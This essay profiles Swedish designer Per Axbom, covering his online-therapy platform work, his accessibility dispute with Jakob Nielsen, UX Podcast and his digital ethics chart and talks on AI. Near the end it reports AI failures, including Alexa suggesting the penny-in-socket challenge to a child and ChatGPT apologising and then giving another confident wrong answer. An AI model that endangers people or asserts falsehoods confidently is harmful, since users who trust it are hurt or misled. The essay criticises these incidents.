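# Per Axbom: design career, digital ethics and writing on AI harms

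## Design and accessibility work in Sweden, and UX Podcast

Per Axbom is a Swedish designer, consultant, teacher and writer who has worked with the web since the mid-1990s. People who follow debates about AI are most likely to come across him through his blog, where he has filed more than 90 posts under digital ethics. They include a guide to the stages at which bias enters machine learning, a note on the EU's AI Act and a summary of the White House's executive order on AI. He has spent most of his design career in Stockholm and a good deal of it in public health care.

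Axbom works in user experience (UX) design. UX designers plan how a digital service works for its users by interviewing them, building prototypes and watching them try the prototypes out. Accessibility is the related work of making digital services usable by people with disabilities, such as blind people who use a screen reader, a program that reads web pages aloud.

The dates and job descriptions that follow come from Axbom himself unless another source appears beside them.

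### From Jönköping to independent work

Axbom was born in Liberia and lived in Saudi Arabia and Tanzania while growing up. He has moved house about 27 times, mostly before he turned 20. He studied media and communication science in Jönköping, in southern Sweden, from 1992 to 1995. In his CV, he recalls writing for the student magazine, spending a summer on a novel and getting the top grade for a dissertation on how literary translators adapt a book to a new culture.

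He then held two jobs in Stockholm, both connected to student life. In the second, from 1996 to 1998, he was responsible for a sports catalogue with a circulation of 60,000 and built his employer's first website. After that, he did web work for Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company. Until 2000 he ran Eriweb, an online knowledge centre for web editors.

In 2000 he moved into consultancy, where he hosted seminars and helped build up the business. From 2006 to 2010 he advised clients on usability and accessibility, trained their staff, evaluated their suppliers and handled other tasks that fell to website owners. For about a year he also wrote a monthly column for *Datormagazin*, the computer magazine from which he had learned programming as a boy. Each column explained how to build an interactive feature then new on the web, such as a form that completes a user's typing, and how to make it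 pleasant to use.

Axbom has worked for himself since about 2010. FunnelFeedr's company directory entry, *Axbom Innovation AB*, lists that as the year his firm was founded and shows one employee. By 2016 he had consulted for more than 40 organisations, according to *Per Axbom* (2016), his speaker biography for UXLx, a design conference in Lisbon.

### Online therapy and the national health services

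From 2013 to 2017, Axbom was UX lead for what he describes as the first Swedish platform built to offer cognitive behavioural therapy to the whole country. It is the largest project in the record. The therapy is a structured treatment in which patients with conditions such as anxiety or depression practise changing how they think and act. Clinics can deliver much of it over the internet because it is organised into steps and exercises.

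Axbom joined before design work began and describes himself as a key contributor to the preliminary study, which had to establish what the service would require of its users and of the people building it. He interviewed people who had already been through online therapy, then helped make an early prototype in Bootstrap, a free kit of ready-made web components that lets designers show people a clickable page before the system is finished. As the platform was developed, he kept adjusting the design, using further interviews and usability tests, in which a researcher gives people a task and watches where they get stuck. Workshops included stakeholders and industry professionals, and he later helped evaluate pilots with clinics and patients. His daily work also included talking to designers and developers and attending meetings.

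Official documents confirm that the platform exists, but not his part in it. According to SKL (2014), the association of Sweden's municipalities and regions, the project grew out of a scheme for helping people with long-term pain, anxiety or depression back to work. From 2012 the scheme included money for a technical platform. SKL made an agreement with the Ministry of Health and Social Affairs and contracted Inera, which runs shared digital services for Swedish health care. Inera gave the development work to 1177 Vårdguiden, the national health advice service. SKL was later renamed SKR, and its *Program på stöd- och behandlingsplattformen (SoB)* (2023) states that the ministry paid for development from 2013 to 2015 and that the platform, called Stöd och behandling ("support and treatment"), has run since 2015.

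The dates, national scope and subject all match Axbom's account, so this is almost certainly the same platform. SKR's history of it covers institutions, not individual staff. The evidence for his role is his own account and the 2016 conference biography, which lists him as UX lead for the previous three years. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, but UXLx published this one for an audience of designers while the work was going on, which makes an invented role less likely.

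In an archived social media post, Axbom reported that 19 of Sweden's 21 counties were using the platform, with the last two about to start, and called it "easily my proudest work". SKR found that by 2023 every region had joined, and together they offered 518 different programmes. Nearly seven in ten dealt with mental health, and most of the others were for physical conditions such as osteoarthritis. Use varied by region, with the most active starting four times as many programmes per inhabitant as the least active.

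It is hard to tell how much of this reflects good design. Regions and private companies wrote the treatment programmes, and the number on offer tripled between 2020 and 2021, years after Axbom had left the role. SKR counted the programmes and how often clinics started them, but did not compare the interface with any alternative. The figures do show that he worked on a service that lasted. He did so under constraints most web designers never meet, because the platform falls under the same rules as medical devices.

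Axbom's CV is the only source for his work from 2017 to 2022, when he worked more widely across the national health services. He estimates that he has worked with almost half of them at some point. He did research and design for a chatbot, worked on a new interface for health advice that could handle video and images, and contributed to home testing for Covid-19. He also led workshops, advised managers, and made diagrams and videos to explain how services worked.

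### Accessibility and the argument with Jakob Nielsen

Axbom dates his involvement in accessibility to the early 2000s. He has written a free Swedish e-book on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard for accessible websites. His view of the field is clearest in his dispute with Jakob Nielsen, one of the best-known figures in usability and a co-founder of the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, whose *Alertbox* column Axbom followed in the 1990s. Nielsen (2024) declared some 30 years of accessibility work a "miserable failure" in *Accessibility Has Failed*, published on February 29, and proposed that generative AI, which produces text, images or other output from patterns in large collections of data, should take over.

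Nielsen judges a system by the same criteria for every user, disabled or not: whether it is easy to learn, lets people work fast and is pleasant to use. He doesn't treat following a standard as a goal in itself. He argued that computers still do badly on these criteria for disabled people, partly because of cost. Disabilities vary so much that few companies can afford to test a design with people who have each kind. Most therefore ignore accessibility, or spend just enough to pass a checklist and never learn whether a disabled person can use the result.

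Nielsen also saw a limit that money could not remove, because a screen reader turns a two-dimensional page into a single stream of speech. Sighted people can glance over the page and pick out what they want, while blind people must listen to the whole stream or skip parts and miss what they contain. He made an exception for old people and adults who read poorly, because simpler navigation and plainer text already help both groups.

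Nielsen's remedy was to have an AI system generate a new interface each time someone opens an app, which he expected in perhaps five years. For a blind person, the system would skip the visual page and build a spoken interface directly from the underlying data and functions, with shorter wording because listening is slower than scanning. For a weak reader, it would lower the reading level. Designers would write the rules for the AI to follow and give up control of the exact screen. Nielsen compared this to responsive web design, which rearranges a page to fit a phone or a large monitor and had already made designers give up pixel-perfect layouts.

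Axbom answered Nielsen within about two days, point by point and somewhat heatedly. He first argued that if accessibility has failed because computers are still hard to use, then usability has failed too, despite having had more time to succeed. He took Nielsen's cost argument to mean that there is no use in solving any problem because nobody can solve them all. Nielsen had dismissed testing with disabled people as something that "will never happen", and Axbom replied that it was already happening in many places. He worried most that managers looking for an excuse to drop their accessibility budgets could now quote a famous usability expert.

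Axbom also disputed a smaller point about alt text, the written description of an image that a screen reader reads aloud. Nielsen had asked ChatGPT to describe a poster of a bear in a ranger's hat, and he presented the 69-word result as the kind of description many accessibility advocates would demand. Axbom called this a straw man. He wrote that accessibility teachers have for decades told people to fit the description to the context, which is close to what Nielsen himself recommended. He also pointed out that a generative tool had written the bad description, and that Nielsen's article went on to recommend generative tools as the solution.

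Axbom listed nine objections to the generated interface itself, several of them drawn from practical design work. Many people with disabilities depend on a page staying the same because they remember where things are. A support worker cannot talk a caller through a screen if the two see different versions. To fit an interface to someone's needs, a company must first collect detailed information about those needs, which Axbom saw as surveillance. If the AI rewrites medical advice or a safety checklist, it may introduce errors, and someone may follow them. He also raised legal doubts, such as whose version counts in a dispute over terms, and objected to the energy used to generate every page on the fly.

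Axbom has the stronger argument about whether accessibility has failed. Nielsen presented no measurements of how disabled people fared in 1996 and in 2024, so his claim of "miserable failure" is an impression. Axbom offers little evidence of progress, mainly a link to before-and-after examples from the firm Axess Lab, but the burden of proof was on Nielsen because he made the sweeping claim.

The proposal is easier to defend. Most of the practical objections depend on the interface changing between visits or differing between people. If a system built a spoken interface once from the underlying data and then left it unchanged, the complaint about predictability would no longer apply, though those about support and surveillance would. Axbom said little about that idea, except that Nielsen ignored how blind people navigate the web on touch screens. He did think AI assistants that navigate and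 fetch content under the user's supervision could greatly improve accessibility, without new interfaces for existing websites.

Other specialists took the reply seriously. The accessibility specialist Hidde de Vries quoted Axbom in a round-up of responses, *Jakob Nielsen's problematic claims about accessibility*. He also quoted Léonie Watson, who objected that generative AI barely understands accessibility, and Matt May, who pointed out that Nielsen had not cited a single blind user. In August 2024 Axbom added a note to his post saying that Nielsen had retired from Nielsen Norman Group in 2023, and that its co-founder Don Norman had written to say he disagreed with Nielsen.

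Nielsen's five-year forecast runs to about 2029, so its outcome is still unknown. *Generative UI reshapes design practice not design relevance* (2026), a position paper by researchers in UX design and governance, is closer to Axbom's view on responsibility. The researchers observed a design process that used generative tools and judged the tools powerful, but wanted designers to stay accountable for what the tools overlook, including regulatory requirements. However, they studied software that helps designers work, and a screen generated anew for each visitor is harder to check.

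### UX Podcast

Axbom's other long-running project, UX Podcast, began in May 2011, when he and James Royal-Lawson, a designer and digital analyst with a degree in economics, were flying home to Stockholm from UXLx, a conference in Lisbon. According to UX Podcast's *About the show*, both had noticed that much of the talk there was about frustration with organisational silos, where departments work on the same product without talking to each other. They drew mind maps on the flight, Axbom contributed a web address from his large collection of unused ones, and they released a pilot episode about the conference within days.

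UX Podcast has four formats. In link shows the hosts discuss articles they have come across, and in guest shows they interview someone. Topic shows cover one subject, and event shows are reports from conferences. Five other people have stood in as co-hosts, including the Swedish usability writer Jonas Söderström.

Accessibility recurs throughout the UX Podcast episode guide, from an episode on accessibility for designers in 2018 to one on dark mode in January 2025. The episode of December 30, 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, covered both ChatGPT and design for people who have difficulty with numbers.

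UX Podcast stood out for its regularity. In an update dated March 23, 2023, preserved on Chartable, the hosts said they had released 277 episodes in a row, one every other Friday since episode 33. That count matches the latest episode number at the time, 310, and the listings for that winter are dated exactly two weeks apart. By their own count, the hosts had also passed 2.5 million downloads, or roughly 8,000 per episode, a solid following for a specialist show about design.

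The same update ended the streak, and from August 2023 the hosts published in yearly seasons with breaks between them. The last full episode in UX Podcast's feed is a May 2025 interview with Karen Hawkins about accessible design systems, the shared libraries of buttons, forms and other parts that companies use to build their products. A two-minute message on July 1, 2025 closed the third season. Apple Podcasts' *UX Podcast* page lists 345 episodes and active years of 2011 to 2025. In June 2026, Play Podcasts' *UX Podcast* page listed the most recent episode as twelve months old, so the show published nothing in roughly the first half of 2026. It is unclear whether it returned in the second half.

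### The STIMDI award and the trouble with self-published praise

In 2016 Axbom received the main prize of STIMDI, the Swedish association for human-computer interaction. STIMDI has awarded the prize since 1997 to people who advance research and development in the field or bring researchers and practitioners together. The jury, whose reasons Axbom reproduces on his website, called him a "long-standing and valued UXer, lecturer and podcaster", credited him with raising awareness of good usability, and thanked him for mentoring in STIMDI's programme. It also praised him for using his background in media and communication science to find new ways to communicate UX.

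These are other people's words, so they are better evidence than anything Axbom writes about himself, even if they appear on his site. They are also fairly specific. The jury honoured him as a teacher and communicator it knew from its own mentoring work, and did not single out any product he had designed.

Axbom himself wrote the page that carries the jury's statement, using the third person, for people who search the web for a UX expert in Sweden. It credits him with "a big influence on the industry in Sweden" and presents him as a voice that people in the profession generally regard as significant, without naming any of them. In a postscript, he jokes that if an AI tool raves about his expertise, it has probably ingested this page.

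The joke describes a real weakness in biographical evidence. A language model learns from web pages or looks them up to answer a question, and a page written in the third person reads much like an outsider's assessment. The chatbot may repeat the praise without mentioning who wrote it. If a directory or an event organiser then copies the chatbot's answer, a reader who checks several places will find that they agree, even though Axbom is the original source for all of them.

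The parts of Axbom's career that can be checked independently have mostly held up, and nothing suggests that he invented it. But his CV contains a small slip in its dates. He lists his International Baccalaureate, a secondary-school diploma, as 1992–1994 at a school in Sigtuna, north of Stockholm, but those years fall within the period he gives for his university studies in Jönköping, some 300 kilometres away.

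## From design ethics to the 2021 chart of digital harms

In 2016, the year STIMDI honoured him for raising awareness of usability, Axbom argued in a talk that websites can be too easy to use. He gave the 15-minute talk, *The Invisible Problem with Fairy Tale Experiences*, on May 26 at UXLx, a design conference in Lisbon. It grew out of a short Swedish talk he had given the year before. In *Noteworthy*, a list of his own work, Axbom calls the Lisbon talk his first in English on design ethics and "the start of something new".

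### The case for friction

In Axbom's story, a girl known as Red Riding Hood wants a green hoodie to wear on a visit to her grandmother. She buys one in three clicks, because the shop fills in her address and charges her account automatically. She notices the high shipping cost and a delivery date after the visit only when she reads the confirmation. She wanted to show her grandmother a new version of herself and now she can't, even though the site does well by the usual measures. People who test it finish the task easily, and it sells plenty of hoodies. A designer in the audience tweeted the moral as "Task completion is not the same as goal fulfillment", and Axbom has kept the tweet on his site with many other reactions.

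Axbom explains that people stop thinking when something is easy enough, which is fine for a light switch but risky for a loan. He had turned on Amazon's one-click ordering himself, then turned it off after 20 separate orders for 20 books. At the Swedish online grocer Mathem, a special offer put a 6 in the quantity box beside the usual picture of one litre of milk, so he ended up with 18 litres after three clicks. Designers often repeated the story that the bank HSBC sold far more mortgages after cutting a form from 17 fields to three, but Axbom had never heard anyone ask how many of the borrowers took on debts they couldn't handle.

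Axbom wanted designers to put some obstacles back at the points where a person might want to reconsider. His favourite example was a firm that rented rooms to coaches. Signing up took him three days. To get his password, he had to watch a video about his responsibilities as a customer, in which the speaker gave out the password one letter at a time.

The examples don't all support the same conclusion. The milk order is an ordinary design fault that a clearer label would fix. The mortgage form fits the argument best, but Axbom had no figures on what happened to the borrowers. Friction also harms some people, since a three-day sign-up keeps out those who read slowly or tire easily. It is odd that Axbom, an accessibility specialist, didn't address this. He also recommended showing a loading animation when nothing needs to load, which gives people time to think by misleading them. He did see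 part of the problem. When he shared examples of friction that attendees had sent him, he warned that he found some of them "ethically dubious".

### Hidden persuaders

Axbom widened the argument in September 2017 at EuroIA, a European conference for people who organise information on websites and in other services. Sixty years earlier, in *The Hidden Persuaders*, the American journalist Vance Packard had warned that psychologists at advertising agencies were probing people for hidden weaknesses to influence them (Rhodes, *The new hidden persuaders?*, 2019). In *The Hidden Persuaders of the Digital Age* (2017), Axbom argued that designers now use many of the same techniques to make people subscribe, scroll and buy, while claiming to put users first. Designers study biases such as loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In his view, they should use that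 knowledge to protect people from their biases.

The useful part of the talk is a four-step chain. An organisation puts in money and work (the input) and makes a product (the output). The product has an immediate result (the outcome), and then longer-term effects on people or the planet (the impact). Companies usually measure the first three but rarely the impact. Axbom used push notifications as an example. They help people remember to do something, which is the outcome, but the impact may be stress, lost concentration and worse work. He applied this to online therapy, his field since 2013, where notifications could add to the stress of overworked psychologists and so harm patients.

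He also gave Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, as an example of a company that responded well. Its members had posted warnings about Black people who were only doing ordinary things such as parking a car. Axbom credited the company with listening, taking responsibility, being open about the problem and adding friction, with support from its leaders.

The comparison with Packard is loose, because his persuaders drew on psychoanalysis, while a designer can test which of two buttons gets more clicks. Axbom's slides also contain no evidence of how effective any of these techniques are. The chain doesn't depend on how well they persuade, though, since a notification can wear people down without persuading them of anything.

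### *Digital Compassion* and the teaching

Axbom set out to write a full book on these ideas, called *Misusability*. In November 2019 he reported that it was still in drafts and pointed readers to a shorter handbook he had finished instead, *Digital compassion* (2019). The handbook is pocket-sized, runs to 96 pages and also exists in Swedish. He wrote it for people who commission digital services as well as those who build them.

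A project team that follows his method starts by looking for people it has overlooked. The team's main tool is the Inclusive Panda, a diagram that Axbom uses in workshops and develops further in the handbook. The panda's head represents everyone who uses the service, and the snout represents the people the team is designing for. One ear represents people who could benefit but whom the design excludes, such as those with certain disabilities. The other represents people the team should keep out because they would hurt others or be harmed themselves. The nose, inside the snout, represents people in the target group who end up worse off.

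The handbook also has a chapter on finding the neglected story. Axbom illustrated this in a 2022 keynote, *How to Build the Good and Responsible Thing*, with an imaginary AI therapy app. In the story the team wants to tell, a 36-year-old developer with social anxiety practises with the app and makes a new friend. In the neglected story, a child with abusive parents confides in the app and never gets help.

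The team then has to decide which harms matter most. Axbom gives it four questions: how bad the effect is, how much the product contributes to it, how likely it is, and how burdened the affected people already are. He admits there are no formal scales for the answers and says they are for comparing harms. The team should do this before launch and keep listening afterwards, since it won't foresee everything.

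None of this requires a specialist, but it does require an employer willing to act on the answers. Axbom's main appeal to employers is that ethics is profitable. In the 2022 keynote he told his audience that any company will lose to a more ethical rival that serves the same needs. Hogia's *UX Sweden 2025* (2025) was still advertising his talk with the promise of making compassion a competitive advantage. He gives no evidence for the claim in the keynote, and it is hard to reconcile with his other work. He had called one-click ordering incredibly profitable for Amazon, and his chart describes a market that rewards companies for surveillance. If that is right, a careful company may well lose to a careless one unless the law or its customers intervene.

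He works through individual cases on his blog, axbom.com. He has been blogging since 1997, and his posts on ethics cover subjects such as how abusive partners could use Apple's tracking devices, how a person's typing rhythm can identify them, and child labour in Congolese mines. The accompanying newsletter, formerly called *Pandamonium* and *The Edge of Digital Ethics*, is now *My Next Heartbeat*.

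Axbom also teaches a course called Ethics in Design at Nackademin, a Swedish vocational college. For three years he led a track in Ambition Empower, a subscription programme for design leaders. According to Axbom, members could keep up with a track in under ten minutes a day on average, through independent work and live video meetings. Likely topics included how to raise an ethical problem with decision-makers and what to do when harm is already under way. Axbom quotes a student who found one of his courses among the most mentally taxing so far because it made students confront their own views on ethics. He chose which student comments to quote, so they are better evidence of his aims than of how often he achieves them.

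### The Elements of Digital Ethics

Axbom published *The Elements of Digital Ethics*, his best-known work on the subject, on March 1, 2021. The chart names 32 areas of possible harm, which he calls elements, and he later modelled a chart about AI on it. On the chart's page, Axbom defines digital ethics as applied ethics in which organisations and professionals try to remove or reduce the harm that results from their digital work. This definition covers what designers and their employers should do, but barely covers what users owe one another or how to share the benefits of technology.

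| Section | What it covers | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation (8) | Companies and public bodies that make digital services | Digital gaslighting, Digital obfuscation, Ethicswashing, Lack of ethical ownership, Monoculture, Naive recklessness, Power concentration, Unaccountability |
| Machine (4) | Features of automated systems that make harm worse | Algorithmic injustice, Invisible decision-making, Psycho-engineering, Viral reproduction |
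| Society (5) | Effects on shared values and habits | Attention economy, Rampant harassment, Rule of quantity, Surveillance capitalism, Technosolutionism |
| Human (6) | Direct harm to people's wellbeing | Abuse enablement, Behavior suppression, Biometric abuse, Exclusion, Privacy devaluation, Voice suppression |
| Supervision (5) | Obstacles to controlling harm | Education defects, Geographic resistance, Permanent impact, Private public spaces online, Regulation defects |
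| Environment (4) | Problems that makers treat as secondary | Ecological neglect, Supply chain neglect, Unequal access, Worker endangerment |

Monoculture, in the Organisation section, means that people from similar backgrounds build most digital services, and that people like them get most of the benefit. Invisible decision-making, in the Machine section, refers to automated decisions that hardly anyone can trace, sometimes not even the company that owns the code. Technosolutionism, in the Society section, is the habit of turning to digital technology whenever a problem comes up and ignoring the problems it creates.

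"Abuse enablement", under Human, covers cases such as a violent partner who controls the lights, locks and cameras in a shared home. "Private public spaces online", under Supervision, concerns public debate on platforms whose owners set the rules. "Supply chain neglect" is under Environment, which Axbom uses to mean a product's surroundings, not only nature. His example is cobalt for batteries, which workers often mine in conditions he likens to slavery.

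To keep 32 elements from overwhelming a workshop, Axbom has each group pick three or four from different sections and discuss what harms the combination brings to mind. He says, for example, that combining Unaccountability, Psycho-engineering, Attention economy and Regulation defects can lead to a conversation about addiction, mental health and lack of sleep.

Suppose the group works on a short-video app that starts the next clip automatically. Attention economy is the motive, since the company earns more when people watch for longer, even at two in the morning. Psycho-engineering is the use of detailed data to predict and change behaviour. The app records which clips each person replays or skips, and the company uses this to choose the clip most likely to keep that person awake. Unaccountability means that nobody has to answer for it when a teenager starts falling asleep in class. One manager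 has a target for viewing time, nobody has one for sleep, and the company can blame "the algorithm". Regulation defects mean that a new law may not help much. If lawmakers ban automatic play, the company can replace it with daily rewards for watching, and the lawmakers have to start again.

Any one of these elements alone would have produced a thinner discussion. The group might have settled for a screen-time reminder if it had used only the first, but with all four it has to ask who in the company is responsible for users' sleep. It would still need to do research to find out how many people lose sleep and whether the app is the cause.

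### The correction of May 2022

In the original description of Invisible decision-making, Axbom wrote that the more autonomously algorithms "are allowed to progress", the further they move from human understanding. Axbom and Shamar, a user of the social network Mastodon, argued about that sentence on April 30 and May 1, 2022. Shamar objected that software has no autonomy, because programmers choose the data and how to process it, and the program's behaviour follows from its code and inputs. Shamar therefore argued that a company that describes its software as autonomous is trying to escape its legal responsibility.

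Axbom quickly gave up the word "autonomously" but was more reluctant to give up "progress". He imagined a chatbot that adapts to its conversations and is far better at them five years after its creator's death, and asked whether that wasn't progress. Shamar answered that the programmer had only spread the programming over time, and asked whether Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had produced racist and sexist abuse, had progressed.

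On May 1 Axbom removed the sentence in response to the objection, noting that the sentence could mislead people about accountability. In a blog post about the change, he wrote that he "was called out on this", named Shamar as his critic and agreed with the criticism. In the new sentence, he attributes the difficulty to the number of people involved, the passing of time, links with other systems and faulty documentation.

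Shamar was right about responsibility, because a company that releases a system it can't predict has still chosen to release it. But Axbom went further, writing that software cannot learn what it was not programmed to learn. That is misleading in the other direction, since developers of large language models regularly find abilities that nobody specified. The new sentence also leaves out that such systems are hard to understand largely because training sets their internal numbers. A single careful programmer with perfect documentation would still struggle to explain a given answer.

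The correction was also narrow. Shamar could have made the same objection to the text under Psycho-engineering, where Axbom still writes that machines will know more about people than people know about themselves, and that "authority shifts from human to machine".

### An outside reading

Christina Hendricks of the University of British Columbia gives the fullest independent discussion of the chart in *Elements of Digital Ethics by Per Axbom*. She found it on Mastodon while reviewing work on the ethics of educational technology. A working group at her university had suggested a set of principles for choosing teaching tools. She observed that Axbom's elements are broad areas where harm arises, more than principles or criteria. A university can use them to work out what to ask a supplier, but they don't determine which product it should buy.

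Hendricks valued the chart for its breadth and thought people could add other harms to it, such as physical harm from the postures that devices require. But she saw that its breadth could also leave people wondering where to begin and what one person could change. Reading the chart and similar work persuaded her that principles for choosing tools were only a small part of the job, and that a university would also need to examine who makes the decisions and how people can report harm.

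The chart's main limit is that it doesn't show where to begin, which was her question. Axbom chose the elements himself and did not rank them by severity or likelihood, so a confusing terms-of-service page carries the same weight as forced labour. The elements also differ in kind. Rampant harassment is a harm, Monoculture is a cause of harm, and Geographic resistance, the difficulty of applying national law to global services, is an obstacle to stopping it. The number of elements in a group therefore means little. Organisation has eight and Environment has four, but that doesn't make organisations twice as important. A team can set priorities by asking Axbom's four questions about the impact of each harm it finds, but it has to supply the evidence.

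### The cards and the 13 principles

For the chart's fifth anniversary in March 2026, Axbom turned the elements into playing cards on a free website. He left most descriptions alone but renamed three elements: Privacy devaluation became Privacy Loss, Worker endangerment became Worker Exploitation, and Private public spaces online became Private-Public Infrastructure. In a larger change, every card in *Elements of Digital Ethics* now has questions for a team to discuss. For Technosolutionism, Axbom asks which parts of a service could work without going digital, and whether the team is turning something into code that it could abolish. The questions give a group an easier start than the chart did, though the cards are still in no order of importance.

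The site opened with a second deck, *13 Principles for Good Technology*, which does contain criteria. Axbom based it on *Why I Am not Going To Buy A Computer* (1987) by Wendell Berry, an American writer and farmer. Berry worked with horses and wrote with a pencil, and his wife typed his manuscripts on a 1956 typewriter. He set nine standards for any new tool in his own work. For example, it had to be cheaper than the tool it replaced, use less energy, do demonstrably better work and not disturb anything good, including family relationships.

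Axbom (2025) posted a draft with 12 points on May 23, 2025. He dropped Berry's demands that a tool be small and come from a small, privately owned shop, and added others that suit digital services, such as that people should be able to refuse a technology and that it should not need surveillance to work. The thirteenth principle came from splitting the point about repair in two. Unlike Berry, who wrote rules for himself, Axbom addresses all new technology, but he said in the draft that many of the points have no strict yes-or-no answer.

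Axbom kept Berry's rule about not disturbing good things, though Berry's readers had already found a problem with it. One reader suggested that computers could free wives for more meaningful work. Berry replied that his wife might do the typing because she liked it. The rule can't settle whether a machine should replace an arrangement when people disagree about whether that arrangement is good.

The cards also lack an exception that Axbom had included in the draft. In the draft, a technology could use more energy than its predecessor if it clearly helped people with impaired physical or mental capacity. On the card, it should use less energy, and renewable energy where possible, so an electric wheelchair would fall short because it uses more energy than a manual one.

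## How Axbom came to write about AI, 2022 to 2023

Only four of the 32 elements in Axbom's 2021 chart were specifically about automated systems. On January 20, 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he gave a talk entirely about AI. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute, a human rights research centre in Lund, Sweden, had invited him to open a new lecture series. The institute advertised the talk as a free online event in English (*Raoul Wallenberg Talks #1 Jan 20*). Fourteen months after the talk, he published a long essay about chatbots and the companies that sell them.

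### The human rights talk

*What does AI have to do with Human Rights?* begins with Peter, a maize farmer Axbom met at 19 while on work experience at a seed company in Mozambique. Peter couldn't build a business because the United States sent its surplus maize to Mozambique as aid, and nobody would pay for what they could get free. Axbom said he had been sceptical ever since of grand promises to help people, especially when nobody had talked to those people first.

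Axbom's argument about AI started with the printing press, which spread Western languages, alphabets and ideas far more than others. People came to assume that a book with thousands of copies mattered more than a story in an alphabet known to 10,000 readers. He thought the internet had repeated the pattern. By his figures, 98% of web pages are in just 12 languages, and only 7% of the world's nearly 7,000 languages appear in published material online. The second figure counts a language with a few hundred speakers the same as English, so it doesn't show how many people have no web pages in a language they can read.

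AI systems then learn from this lopsided record. Axbom's first example was a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants. It learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and rated male candidates higher. Amazon made the tool neutral to terms such as "women's chess club captain" but scrapped it because the company couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

His second example was Google Photos, which in 2015 labelled a picture of two Black friends "gorillas". Google responded by blocking searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys, and Axbom said the block was still there in 2022. In 2020, another Google system labelled a handheld thermometer a gun in a picture where the hand holding it was dark-skinned. Someone cropped the picture to the hand and the thermometer, then edited the hand to look white, and the system called the object a monocular. This is the best evidence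 in the talk, because only the skin colour differed between the two cropped versions. But it is a single picture, so it can't show how often the error happened.

Axbom then discussed people who are missing from the data. Many models for reading chest X-rays had learned from one hospital's images and looked for only a limited number of findings. He pointed out that the X-rays did not come from Namibia, Sierra Leone or Libya. The worry is reasonable, but he had no figures on how much worse the models did for patients in those countries. He also stressed the limits that IBM's researchers had described, although his reading list includes an IBM post reporting preliminary reads as good as an entry-level radiologist's.

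A system that misjudges people can do so on a large scale. Axbom recalled that the Nazis had used IBM's punched-card machines to identify and locate Jews. He warned the audience not to picture killer robots as monstrous machines, because some already existed as web forms that decide who can get financial help.

When such a system does harm, it is hard to say who should answer for it. Axbom had considered this question for a system that assists therapists. If a design error hurt a patient, he expected the therapist to be blamed. The owners, the engineers, the data suppliers and the staff who chose the system would probably escape blame, though they would be praised if it worked. He used the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs a crash, and this protects the technology's reputation.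 Axbom gave no example of a therapist who had been blamed in this way.

His last step was about power. He put the number of AI engineers at three million, or 0.04% of humanity, and said that they could build machines to decide who gets a job or whom the courts trust. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's summary of the talk gives the share as 0.0004%, which is a hundred times too small. The world had about 7.9 billion people at the time:

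3,000,000 ÷ 7,900,000,000 ≈ 0.00038, or about 0.04%

Whoever wrote the summary probably forgot to multiply by 100 when converting the fraction to a percentage. Engineers may also be the wrong people to count, because most of them don't decide what their employer sells. Axbom's slides for the talk (2022) show owners and engineers as separate actors. The group with real power is probably much smaller than three million.

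Axbom still ended by saying "I believe in AI" and that he didn't want to stop progress, only to change how people define and distribute it. He shared that ending again in August 2023, well into the excitement over ChatGPT (Axbom, 2023).

### The March 2023 essay

By then, he had also begun writing about the products themselves. On March 20, 2023, he published *AI responsibility in a hyped-up world*, his own English translation of a long text he had written in Swedish. He wrote it partly for managers whose staff had begun using chatbots, sometimes without telling them. One of his examples was a doctor who had typed a patient's name and diagnosis into ChatGPT to generate a letter to an insurance company.

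Axbom (2023) first objected to the word "AI". AI had become an academic focus in 1956, but he thought technology companies now used the term mainly for marketing. It suggests a thinking machine and is vague enough that a seller never has to say what the product does. He liked former Italian member of parliament Stefano Quintarelli's replacement, "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences" (SALAMI), a name that would lead few people to ask whether they could fall in love with the software.

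The new name didn't catch on, even with its supporters. In July 2023, Axbom admitted it was hard to discuss the problems without using the industry's language. The linguist Emily Bender, whose view of the term he shared, has the same difficulty. Bender (2026) still calls "AI" a marketing term but uses it in her slides after defining what she means by it.

Axbom next argued that companies had designed their chatbots' manners to make users form an emotional bond with an object. Microsoft's Bing chatbot scattered emojis through its replies, and ChatGPT apologised when a user caught it in an error, then confidently gave another wrong answer. Axbom had no evidence that anyone at Microsoft had deliberately chosen the emojis. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a habit such as apologising can come out of that training without anyone planning it. But the company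 sees the habit before release and can try to train it away, so leaving it in is also a design decision.

Axbom also argued that a company can't fail at a purpose it never stated. At a Google staff meeting, an employee had asked why search should be the first big use for its chatbot Bard when such models were bad at getting facts right. The product manager Jack Krawczyk replied that "Bard is not search" and described it as a creative friend, but admitted that people would use it for search anyway. Axbom saw the "beta" label as another way to promise less, and noted that Google had kept it on Gmail for five years.

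Axbom was asking for a promise that buyers could test, like a spreadsheet maker's promise that the sums will be right. A company could reply that general tools have no single purpose, but neither does a spreadsheet, and its maker still promises correct sums.

His account of what chatbots can do is now out of date. He wrote that companies built them to give answers that look human, not to think or "even deliver a correct answer", and he compared calling them AI to selling an abacus as a supercomputer. By late 2026, AI systems had solved major open problems in mathematics, with proofs that computers checked step by step. A manager who still relied on the essay to judge these tools would badly underestimate them. The case for renaming them is also weaker, since the SALAMI joke only works if the systems are too simple to deserve the name AI.

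The points about responsibility and humanlike design have held up better because they don't depend on the systems performing poorly. A rare mistake may even do more damage when a chatbot is nearly always right, since its users will have stopped checking its answers.

### Alexa and the penny

Axbom's main example of a company escaping responsibility dates from December 2021. According to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*, Kristin Livdahl and her daughter were stuck indoors in bad weather and had been doing physical challenges from a teacher on YouTube, such as rolling over while balancing a shoe on one foot. The girl then asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for another "challenge to do".

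Alexa suggested a challenge it had "found on the web", telling Livdahl's daughter to push a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. This "penny challenge" had circulated on TikTok and other sites for about a year, and a British fire officer had warned that people could lose fingers, hands or arms. Livdahl shouted "No, Alexa, no!" She later said her daughter was too smart to do such a thing. Amazon said it had acted as soon as it learned of the error and had updated Alexa to stop it recommending the challenge again.

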